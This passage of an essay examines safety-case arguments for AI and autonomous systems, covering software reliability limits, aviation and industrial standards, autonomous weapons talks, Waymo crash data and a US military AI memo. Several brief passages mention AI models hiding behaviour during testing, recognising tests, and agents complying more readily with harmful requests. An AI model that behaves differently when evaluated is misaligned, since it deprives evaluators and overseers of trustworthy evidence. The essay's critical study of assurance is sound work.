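A conventional safety case covers a specified use in a specified environment. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), such cases have relied on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, all of which AI agents tend to lack. The paper offers reusable templates for the claims, arguments and evidence in a safety case for such a system.

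The severity of the problem depends on the agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes agents with a fixed set of tasks and tools from general-purpose ones such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet. For an agent with fixed tools, the list of permissions works much like an operational design domain, and ordinary code can enforce it, but adding a command line and an internet connection removes that protection.

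Testing a component on more tasks is only a partial substitute for predicting its behavior. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports that agents often carry over their ability to do a task to new tasks without carrying over their ability to do it safely. The paper attributes this to the relationship between a task and its safe execution, which can be more complex than that between a task and its execution alone. For example, deleting old files takes the same command in every folder, but whether it is safe depends on what the files are and who still needs them. A high success rate on unfamiliar tasks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

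Evidence that a language model is safe may not hold for an agent built on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that models often comply with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots. It also finds that developers of agents generally lack standardised safety practices.

Habli and colleagues propose the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument to fit general-purpose models into a full safety case. It connects four arguments. An ethical argument covers how benefits and risks are distributed, including whether some people bear only risk. A system argument, based on SACE, covers the hazards of the whole system and their controls. Below the system argument, one argument follows AMLAS for models with a specific purpose and another covers general-purpose models.

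In the argument for general-purpose models, the developer has to show, for each dangerous capability, either that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. The evidence comes from capability tests, independent audits and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. For the agent that cuts a firm's storage costs, this argument might address whether the model hides its behaviour during testing. The system argument would address what could happen once the model has the firm's passwords.

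This division separates evidence that applies everywhere from evidence about a particular use, but it still requires a particular use. Habli and colleagues hold that safety depends on context, and that developers should assess the risk as soon as they know the context of deployment. With a general-purpose agent, that context may change with every user request, and the developer may never learn it. Habli and colleagues also describe research on safety arguments for such models as at an early stage and call for case studies on actual systems.

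The individual arguments also have gaps. *Safety Cases* (2024) rated a set of possible arguments for advanced AI on whether developers could make them soon, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. No argument received full marks on all three criteria.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI developers have adopted the safety case. According to the paper, developers in most of these cases argue that a model is safe to release because they could not find problems with it at that point. Aircraft makers also test their aircraft, but they base their case for safety mainly on decisions made throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm.

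AI developers choose a model's training data, its training methods and the tools an agent can use. Feakins and colleagues give the example of changing a model's training to limit what it can do with chemical or biological weapons. Developers could argue that they have fewer design decisions to cite, because nobody designs a neural network's behaviour piece by piece, and Habli and colleagues accept that designing for safety may be among the hardest aims to achieve with these models. Even so, a safety case can explain the choices developers do make, which gives an assessor more to examine than a list of tests the model passed.

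Even a good safety case would leave some situations uncovered. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) says that no training will cover every situation a robot built for many tasks may meet, and the same is true of software agents. A developer can make a fairly conventional safety case for an agent with one job and six tools. If the agent accepts any request and can run any command, the developer can report how the model behaved in tests and which actions the controls will block, but can't yet show that the agent is acceptably safe for whatever the next user asks.

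## The argument that stronger assurance cannot be had

A developer who can't show that an agent is safe for whatever the next user asks may answer that nobody else could show it either. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Learned components are inevitably unpredictable.
2. No known method gives them the confidence that engineers demand of conventional software.
3. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible.
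4. So engineers who admit the unpredictability and do what they can have met their duty.

The argument is strongest when the engineers have been careful. They have restricted the operating conditions, added monitors, collected evidence and published what they don't know, but the science needed for stronger assurance doesn't exist yet. It seems unfair to blame them for lacking a proof that nobody knows how to write, just as it would be unfair to blame a doctor in 1900 for not prescribing penicillin.

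### How much unpredictability is inevitable

It is mostly true that nobody can foresee what a learned component will do in a single case, but the same is true of ordinary software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that a conventional program is either correct or not. Its failures look random because its inputs come from the outside world. No one can predict which combination of speed, altitude and switch settings will trigger a bug in a flight computer. Regulators certify flight computers anyway, because a safety claim usually concerns how often a system fails and how badly.

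The failure rate of a learned component is easier to determine, as with the vision network's separate miss rates for day and night. It becomes unknowable only if conditions change in ways nobody tracks or the company keeps changing the network. Both happen, but the company can avoid repeated changes to the network and limit untracked changes in conditions.

Unforeseen kinds of failure come closest to being inevitable, but their number depends on the system's design. An agent that can only read files will surprise its testers in fewer ways than one that can also delete them. The argument depends on a claim about the rates or kinds of failure, and that claim is true of only some designs.

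### What testing could not show in 1993

Two papers from 1993 showed that engineers had no way to establish how reliable conventional software was for the most critical uses. The comparison with conventional software assumes that they had established this.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered a flight-control system whose probability of failure over a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. One copy under test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would take 114 years, and a single failure is too few for a good estimate.

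One shortcut engineers had hoped to use was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of repair. On that trend, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones take ever longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

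Another shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But the true rate might be once in 100,000 hours, and there would be a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure in a year of testing. A team that assumed independence would then claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent versions would have. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason for such results is that some inputs are hard for everybody to handle correctly.

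Littlewood and Strigini also worked out how much a flawless record is worth. Suppose an observer with no prior belief watches a program run for t₀ hours without failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even. Even odds of a billion hours require a billion clean hours first.

A good record for the development method adds little assurance. A method that has succeeded ten times out of ten still has about an 8% chance of failing next time, according to the formula that gave the miss rates of the car's three sensors. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal description, but that description may not match the world.

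Highly reliable software did exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly kept to three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But nobody could have demonstrated that reliability until the switches had been in use for a long time.

### How engineers responded

Defenders of the impossibility argument may use these results to argue that society lets people fly in aircraft whose software nobody can prove reliable enough, so it shouldn't ask more of learned components.

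Aviation took a similar path when it chose to rely on good practice instead of statistical proof. According to its software guidance, DO-178, it did so because the available methods did not yield trustworthy figures. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice provides far less assurance than an aircraft needs.

British nuclear guidelines instead capped the reliability that a designer could claim for safety-critical software. However good the software seemed, the designer could not assume that it would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose the plant's protection as a whole may fail at most once in ten million demands, the figure once required at Sizewell B. Because of the cap, the designer must add a backup that fails in at most one in 1,000 of the cases in which the software fails.

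Other work has tried to make the evidence more specific. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) starts from explicit claims, because no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk, and so fail to make it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

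Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that some people had used arguments like theirs to defend the aviation approach. Littlewood and Strigini instead concluded that if engineers can't show that a system meets its requirement, society can deploy it with limited confidence, leave it undeployed, or openly set a less stringent requirement. Setting a lower requirement is a political decision about acceptable risk, and nobody should disguise it as a technical finding. They wanted the acknowledgement of limits to be "a spur" to designing systems that are easier to assess and to collecting better evidence.

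The appeal to parity is also weak because good practice for conventional software relies partly on traceable requirements, which a neural network lacks. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, says that AI methods are very different from those the conventional safety standards recommend. It concludes that developers will have to fill the gap with alternative safety arguments. Certifiers accepted other evidence in place of the statistical proof that flight software lacked, but a learned component lacks much of that evidence as well as the proof.

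On the other hand, many learned components don't need the reliability of a flight computer. RAND's benchmark for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, is about one death per 3 million hours at an average of 30 mph. That is over 300 times the rate of one per billion hours, and Butler and Finelli would class it as moderate reliability. A large fleet of autonomous taxis can accumulate enough driving to check whether it meets such a figure, provided its software and operating conditions don't change much during that time. So the claim that no method can give enough confidence is about right for a learned flight controller on which every life aboard depends, but too pessimistic for a taxi that has to match human drivers.

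### What engineers can still do

The premise that no one can have a duty to do the impossible is known in philosophy as "ought implies can", and many philosophers accept some form of it. But it doesn't justify releasing a system whose safety can't be assured. The duty is either to assure the system or not to expose people to it, and a company that can't assure a system can nearly always choose not to release it.

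The doctor in 1900 had a patient who was already ill, whereas a company that releases a new system often creates the danger itself. A closer comparison is a surgeon who lacks the skill for an operation the patient can do without, and that lack of skill is a reason not to operate. ACM's code similarly says that a system whose risks nobody can predict "should not be deployed" without frequent reassessment.

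An individual engineer may have no power to stop a release, and may only be able to report the missing evidence and refuse to sign the safety case. But the company can choose not to release the system.

Companies also have options between full release and none. A company can narrow the function, as the Finnish healthcare developer did by cutting features, or sometimes use a conventional component for the critical part. For example, a warehouse robot does not need to recognise people if it stops whenever a laser scanner detects an object in its path. Driverless metro trains ran in Lille from 1983 without any learned component, because platform doors kept passengers off the track.

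These options have drawbacks, and pointing them out is the defenders' best reply. A city can't put doors along every pavement. A taxi that stopped for every object would stop for blown leaves and plastic bags, and other drivers might run into it. Nobody has written adequate rules for recognising pedestrians, and having them might not help with assurance. Littlewood and Strigini argue that replacing software with hardware doesn't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the complexity of the function, which stays the same. Much of their argument also applies to replacing a neural network with a million hand-written rules.

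Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two kinds of case. In the first, a company wants to use a computer to replace something that is already safe enough, such as a working alarm system. If the computer would need extreme reliability just to keep the risk the same, they advise scepticism. In the second, the computer makes possible something new and better, as in fly-by-wire aircraft, whose computers can protect against some pilot errors. Avoiding the computer is then usually not an option, but whoever weighs its benefits against its drawbacks should use the modest reliability that engineers can demonstrate, not the higher figure they hope for.

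The phrase "do what they can" also leaves out that what developers can assure depends partly on what they choose to build. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini reject any fixed numerical limit on what engineers can assure, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the state of knowledge. Cheaper computers, for example, had already made much longer simulated tests possible. A company that gives an agent unrestricted access to a command line, and then finds that it can't bound the agent's behaviour, is partly responsible for that impossibility and can't reasonably cite the part it caused in its defence.

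### Civil aviation

The current guidance for conventional aviation software, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, still relies on good practice. For the most critical software, developers must show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. Processing a single image may run nearly every line of the program that multiplies a neural network's weights, so the network can pass much of this check almost trivially, and the result provides hardly any information about the weights themselves.

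The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to show that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model works well enough on data it has not seen. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that keep learning in service. EASA expects that applicants will not always be able to open the "black box" far enough, in which case they must mitigate the remaining risk by other means. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

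Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have worked on a joint process standard for learned components, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Their drafts concentrate on models that finish training before they enter service. Under both efforts, an applicant who lacks the traditional evidence has to supply a different kind and accept limits on the component's role. Littlewood and Strigini questioned whether the evidence required by DO-178 was good enough for the most critical functions. The same question applies to the new kind of evidence, and documenting the training process well doesn't settle it.

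### Industrial functional safety

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in factories, process plants and similar settings. It ranks safety functions by integrity level from 1 to 4. A level 4 function that operates continuously should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at this level, while another part acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that the standard's users still didn't agree on what reliability they could claim from following the practices for a given level.

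The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and lists it as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. A developer may still use it after explaining why and getting the assessor's agreement.

ISO and IEC published a broader technical report, TR 5469, in 2024. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Developers can apply existing safety standards to class I. Those standards aren't enough for class II, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. Nobody has identified such methods for class III. The report therefore accepts that stronger assurance is sometimes unavailable, and treats this as a limit of the technology that designers must work around. It also distinguishes between AI that makes safety decisions and AI kept separate from the safety function. A poorly understood network might be unacceptable for shutting down a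 reactor but harmless for scheduling its maintenance. A planned successor, TS 22440, is to contain requirements as well as guidance.

The IET recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences may be severe. It also concedes that there are no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, had listed objectives for autonomous systems, such as tolerating inputs that don't match the training data, but described them as not yet "proven through use". A developer can satisfy every item on such a list without knowing how much safer the system has become.

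### Weapons

In warfare, a lack of evidence led the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, to recommend in 2021 that states expressly prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines these as weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and gives the example of machine learning that changes how a weapon works after it is activated.

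The legal reasoning rests on a rule that predates AI, under which the laws of war forbid weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. A commander must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active. A commander who can't do this cannot lawfully use the weapon, even if its unpredictability is openly acknowledged.

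The ICRC's proposed ban covers autonomous weapons whose range of possible effects is too wide or too poorly understood. This can include a landmine, even though it uses no machine learning. The ICRC doesn't require anyone to predict each individual strike. The user of any autonomous weapon, even a ship's missile defence system, doesn't know exactly what it will strike or when. The ICRC would still allow the missile defence system under restrictions, because it targets missiles and a human operator can intervene.

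The boundary of the banned category is unclear. In an undated statement, the ICRC says that the category would include weapons that learn their targets during use, "and perhaps machine learning-controlled autonomous weapons in general", which could cover a great many weapons. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns particularly about non-deterministic AI, but the behaviour of a deterministic network with frozen weights may be just as hard to predict.

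States have argued over how much predictability to demand. In an earlier round of expert talks, most delegations supported a requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, but the group left it out of its conclusions. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants complained in January 2026 that such language was missing again. By July, the draft included it. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes one clause that prohibits using weapons whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, and another that requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiation but regretted that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

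On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling for negotiations. Fakti's *UN begins debate on "killer robots"* reports a result of 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The United States and Russia have argued that existing law already covers these weapons. A state that holds this view can still agree that a weapon with uncontrollable effects is illegal, so voting against the resolution doesn't necessarily mean supporting unpredictable weapons.

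The decision was up to the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who met in Geneva in November and can act only by consensus. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel led the opposition, mainly because they didn't want the future instrument to be binding.

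The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC called this a missed opportunity. For now, a state that admits it can't predict what its weapon will do is bound by the existing laws of war, as interpreted by its own lawyers.

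## The argument from benefits and urgency

A company may concede that it could collect better evidence but argue that people will die while it does so. Crashes on American roads killed more than 37,000 people in 2016. If driverless cars are probably safer than the people they would replace, every extra month of testing keeps those people driving for another month. The resulting deaths are just as real, even though they will not appear in the company's record and nobody will blame the regulator for them.

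This argument is better than the appeal to impossibility because it gives a reason to release the system, not only an excuse for lacking proof. It can be even stronger outside transport. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, point out that in a remote region the alternative to a diagnostic system may be no diagnosis at all, rather than a doctor's. Even a mediocre system could do a lot of good there.

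### The model of Kalra and Groves

The best-known numbers come from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how they modelled 500 possible futures for the United States, varying how safe the cars are at launch, how fast they improve, how quickly people adopt them and how much people drive. Two of those futures show the main result:

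| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars account for 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release future, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every future the two researchers examined, and in most of them it also saved more in the near term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes their finding that even the short-term difference could run to hundreds of thousands of lives. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company, and stated that he and the firms he had worked for had no influence on the report.)

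The early-release scenario did not happen, as nobody could buy such a car in 2020, though Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public that October. By mid-2026 Waymo's cars were driving about 50 million miles a quarter, less than 0.01% of the miles driven in the United States.

Almost all the lives saved in the model are saved late, as rough arithmetic shows. If driverless cars cover 1% of all miles and are 10% safer, they save about 37 people a year. If they cover 80% of miles and are 90% safer, they save about 27,000. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, therefore stress how safe the cars will become over how safe they are at launch. Delaying the whole process by a year would lose roughly the last year's savings, or 27,000 lives by 2070. Delaying only a small first fleet, without slowing later growth, would lose a few dozen.

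The argument therefore depends on which of these a given delay resembles. Kalra and Groves have a reason to expect the more harmful kind: the cars learn from driving, so a larger fleet improves faster. That seems right in general, but it is less obvious that another six months of testing would hold back a forty-year process by six months, since the test cars would still be learning.

A bigger limitation is that regulators in the late-release future are waiting for better cars, while a company asking for weaker assurance wants to avoid waiting for better evidence about the car it already has. The model doesn't address that second kind of delay, because the modellers set the car's safety at launch in every future. A regulator looking at an actual car doesn't know whether it is 10% safer than a human driver or 10% more dangerous, and RAND acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted method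 for telling.

Kalra also thought the right policy probably lay between the two extremes, because a backlash against one bad crash could halt the whole industry. Premature release can therefore cause delay, as Cruise's case illustrates. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks of the 2023 crash in which one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

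### Crash data to June 2026

Far more evidence is available now than Kalra and Groves had, but nearly all of it is about one company, Waymo. Its figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The table's approximate crash counts are calculated from these figures and the reductions on Waymo's safety page. The last column allows for chance variation in Waymo's count at 95% confidence and treats the human figure as exact.

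| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 94 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 8 | 44 | 82% | 64–92% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, as it said when it published the previous set of figures in June (Waymo, 2026). Waymo deserves credit for this, since it removes the temptation to blame the other driver.

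The human crash rate is harder to estimate. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, Waymo takes police data from the areas where its cars operate, adjusts them for location and road type, leaves out freeways, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. The comparison can't fully account for the time of day, and it rarely snows in these cities. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the correction for unreported crashes at 32%. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three-quarters, compared with 82%.

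Clubic also mentions that the taxis often run empty between fares. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which makes the overall injury figure look better but can't explain why so few pedestrians get hurt.

Waymo's cars also crashed less often than human drivers in an outside study. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. In Austin, however, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers. That difference could easily be chance, but the Austin result is still far from the 68% reduction found overall.

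Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several criticisms, including that Waymo's cars carry expensive modern sensors while the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. The benchmark is still suitable for judging whether streets become safer when a robotaxi replaces an average car. For someone choosing between policies, though, the fair comparison is with the best alternative, which might be putting emergency braking in every human-driven car.

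There is not yet enough data to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on deaths. At the national rate in RAND's earlier benchmark, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271 million miles, too few to support a firm conclusion. Clubic notes that Waymo does not have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. Quartz (2026) adds that analysts see it as a limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

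With those reservations, there is now very good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do in these five areas combined. The best point in favour of the benefits argument is that nobody could have had this evidence before release. If a regulator in 2020 had required 271 million driverless miles before allowing release, the cars would not have driven any of them.

But a new company can't use Waymo's record as evidence that its own cars are safe, just as a new drug can't be approved on an old drug's trial results. Even Waymo still starts in a new city with people at the wheel, mapping the streets.

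### Average drivers and careful drivers

Defenders of early release often add that human drivers are unpredictable too. This is plainly true of any single case, but much less true of the rate and kinds of failure. The IIHS could take the rate from 222 billion miles of driving. The kinds of failure are familiar: people drive drunk, tired, too fast or while looking at a phone, and traffic law has developed around those habits over a century.

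Human drivers also make their errors mostly independently, so one driver misjudging a school bus doesn't lead thousands of others to do the same that week. A single software update can introduce the same error across Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 taxis, as its trouble with school buses showed. The comparison with human unpredictability therefore holds for the next trip, but not for a software update that changes the whole fleet.

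The comparison also depends on which human driver is used, because the average crash rate includes drunk drivers. Suppose, using invented but not absurd figures, that impaired or distracted people drive 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often as sober, attentive drivers. The average crash rate is then 1.45 times that of a sober, attentive driver. A car that is 10% better than average, like the one Kalra and Groves launch in their 2020 scenario, would still crash about 30% more often than that driver.

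Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. This protects careful drivers, who would take on extra risk if they switched to a driverless car that was only as safe as the average driver. But if the people who switch are mainly those who would otherwise have driven home drunk, such a car would save lives, and the British standard would keep it off the road.

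Menon and Alexander offer another reason for expecting more of the machine. A driver in an emergency has a second or two to react, and we forgive a wrong choice made under that pressure. An engineer has months to decide how a car will react, and so may have to meet a higher standard. This argument applies well to choices that engineers knowingly made, such as Uber's one-second delay before braking. It is weaker for failures that nobody foresaw, because no engineer chose them.

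### Harms that disappear in the average

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told reporters that dashboards of aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures. He and the legal scholar William Widen have long argued that a favourable total is not enough to make a car safe. Such a total could hide serious harm to one group. If driverless cars tripled the risk for people who now suffer 1% of injuries but cut everyone else's by 82%, injuries would still fall by 79% overall, which is within the statistical uncertainty of Waymo's figures.

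Injuries to pedestrians fell by 93%, so Waymo's cars are not making streets safer for passengers at the expense of people on foot. But pedestrians include office workers, small children and people in wheelchairs, and only about seven pedestrians were injured in total, too few to show how each of those groups has fared. Menon and Alexander hold that shifting risk from some people onto others needs its own explicit justification, even when the total risk falls.

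Crash totals don't distinguish new kinds of harm from familiar ones. The Cruise accident would count as one serious injury, much like any other, even though few human drivers would pull over with a person under the car. A regulator who saw only the total would not know there was a specific fault to repair. Other harms involve no collision. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance and the patient dies, the death won't appear in any of the figures above.

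The benefit may still be real. With a fall of 82%, there could be a good deal of hidden harm without the streets becoming more dangerous overall. But an assessor needs to check more than whether total crashes fell, and hidden harms matter more when the claimed benefit is smaller. If a car is 10% better than average, tripling the risk for that same 1% would wipe out about a fifth of the gain.

### Can anyone know the benefit before release?

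The argument relies on the car being *probably* safer, and somebody has to supply that probability. Imagine a new company that is 80% confident its cars would halve deaths but accepts a 20% chance that they would double them. Over a distance in which human drivers would kill 100 people, the expected number of deaths with the new cars is

0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 80

so release saves 20 lives on average. An assessor who is only 60% confident gets 110 deaths from the same sum, and release now costs 10 lives. The two would agree on everything except how much to trust the car, which is the very thing that assurance is supposed to establish. A company can't use the benefit as a reason to skip the evidence, because without the evidence it doesn't know that there is a benefit.

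However, the calculation partly supports the company's case. It breaks even at 67% confidence, so an assessor who always insists on 95% will reject cars that would, on average, have saved many lives. That seems hard to defend when the alternative is as deadly as human driving, and it is a real argument for requiring less confidence than engineers would for a system that replaces something already safe.

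If the company would detect and withdraw a dangerous car within a year, releasing the car immediately would be better than waiting a year, by the same 20 lives per 100. Injury crashes are common enough that a large fleet would reveal a doubling quite soon, but deaths are so rare that Waymo's entire record to date could barely distinguish a doubled rate from bad luck. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, has warned that the present American system for collecting crash data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Waymo's federal reports list 797 crashes in six months, but they count any physical contact as a crash, and nobody has a comparable count of the scrapes that human drivers never report.

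If 80% is the right figure, release saves 20 lives whether or not the company published its doubts, so any justification for release comes from the benefit rather than the acknowledgement. An honest list of doubts can help other people check the 80%, and they will often arrive at a lower number.

### A short-term rise for a long-term fall

A bolder version of the argument defends releasing cars that are worse than human drivers at first. Suppose the first fleet covers 1% of American miles and is 20% more dangerous than the average driver for three years. On the 2016 figures, about 220 more people would die. If those three years bring all later development forward by even one year, they would prevent about 27,000 deaths by 2070.

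Safety engineers recognise this kind of trade. Menon and Alexander call it long-term risk benefit and note that British nuclear guidance allows a higher short-term risk if it reduces long-term risk. A nuclear operator might, for example, expose workers to some radiation now to empty a decaying waste store. Menon and Alexander say the developer must show that fewer lives will be lost over the long run, and must justify the trade explicitly in the safety case because the short-term risk may not be as low as reasonably practicable. They would use the approach only to adjust a plan that is justified on other grounds.

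The driverless car case does not clearly meet the first condition. The workers' exposure is necessary because no one can empty the store without going near it, but the 220 deaths are necessary only if the company can't learn the same things more safely. Often it can, by putting trained drivers in the cars, keeping to easier streets, or staying at a fleet of hundreds until the cars improve. Each of these slows the learning somewhat and costs money. Under ALARP, the company would have to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to 220 lives, and it is hard to imagine that argument succeeding.

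The long-term figure is also much less certain than the short-term one. The extra deaths follow from a known fleet over three years, while the 27,000 figure depends on adoption, travel and technology decades from now, and on the public tolerating the first three years. Anyone could justify almost any present harm with a large enough forecast. Kalra and Groves did not need the bolder version of the argument, since their early cars are better than the average driver from the first day.

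### Speed in the US military

Competition with a rival creates a different kind of urgency. The Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum of 9 January. The secretary, Pete Hegseth, describes military AI as a race and tells senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means getting an AI system to act as its makers intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word and could conceivably mean agreement among offices, but on either reading the rest of the memo puts assurance at risk.

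Hegseth's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes test and evaluation, certification, and contracting and hiring rules. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. New commercial models should reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Officials are to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and to judge projects by their deployment speed, usage and effect on missions.

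There is a serious case for fielding these systems quickly. In a war, soldiers and civilians die while a useful system is still being tested, and an opponent won't wait for it to be approved. Some military testing rules were written for hardware that stayed the same for twenty years. Applied unchanged to software that changes monthly, they would prevent the military from ever fielding a current version. Hegseth also wants feedback from operators "within days not years", which is a form of evidence, although it is gathered while the system is already in use.

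The comparison of risks is the weak part of the argument. Hegseth estimates neither side, and the memo covers systems for which the answer must differ. One project gives chatbots to three million military and civilian staff. Another develops agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). A clerk can correct a poor summary, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. Moving faster than the enemy only helps if the system is right often enough, which a commander would learn through testing. Treating testing as a blocker assumes that the system already provides the advantage that justifies the hurry.

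Thirty days is also very short for an assessor who has to gather fresh evidence for each new model. The memo still leaves the law in place, since the board can't waive statutes and contracts are to allow "any lawful use" of a model. The laws of war still apply, even when an enemy acts quickly.

In this sentence, Hegseth acknowledges to the department's own leaders that alignment may be imperfect. That acknowledgement does not support the case for speed, which would be stronger if alignment were perfect. The case rests entirely on the claim about the race.

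That claim differs from the argument about road deaths because each side in a race hurries in response to the other, while people die in crashes whatever a company's competitors do. If two rivals each cut six months of testing, neither gains a lead, and both end up with systems they understand less well. Commercial developers face the same problem. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (80,000 Hours, 2026) reports that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its model Astra was safe, partly because the model could recognise a test about half the time, and that OpenAI released it anyway. In 2025, OpenAI had changed its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

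### Anthropic's six weeks

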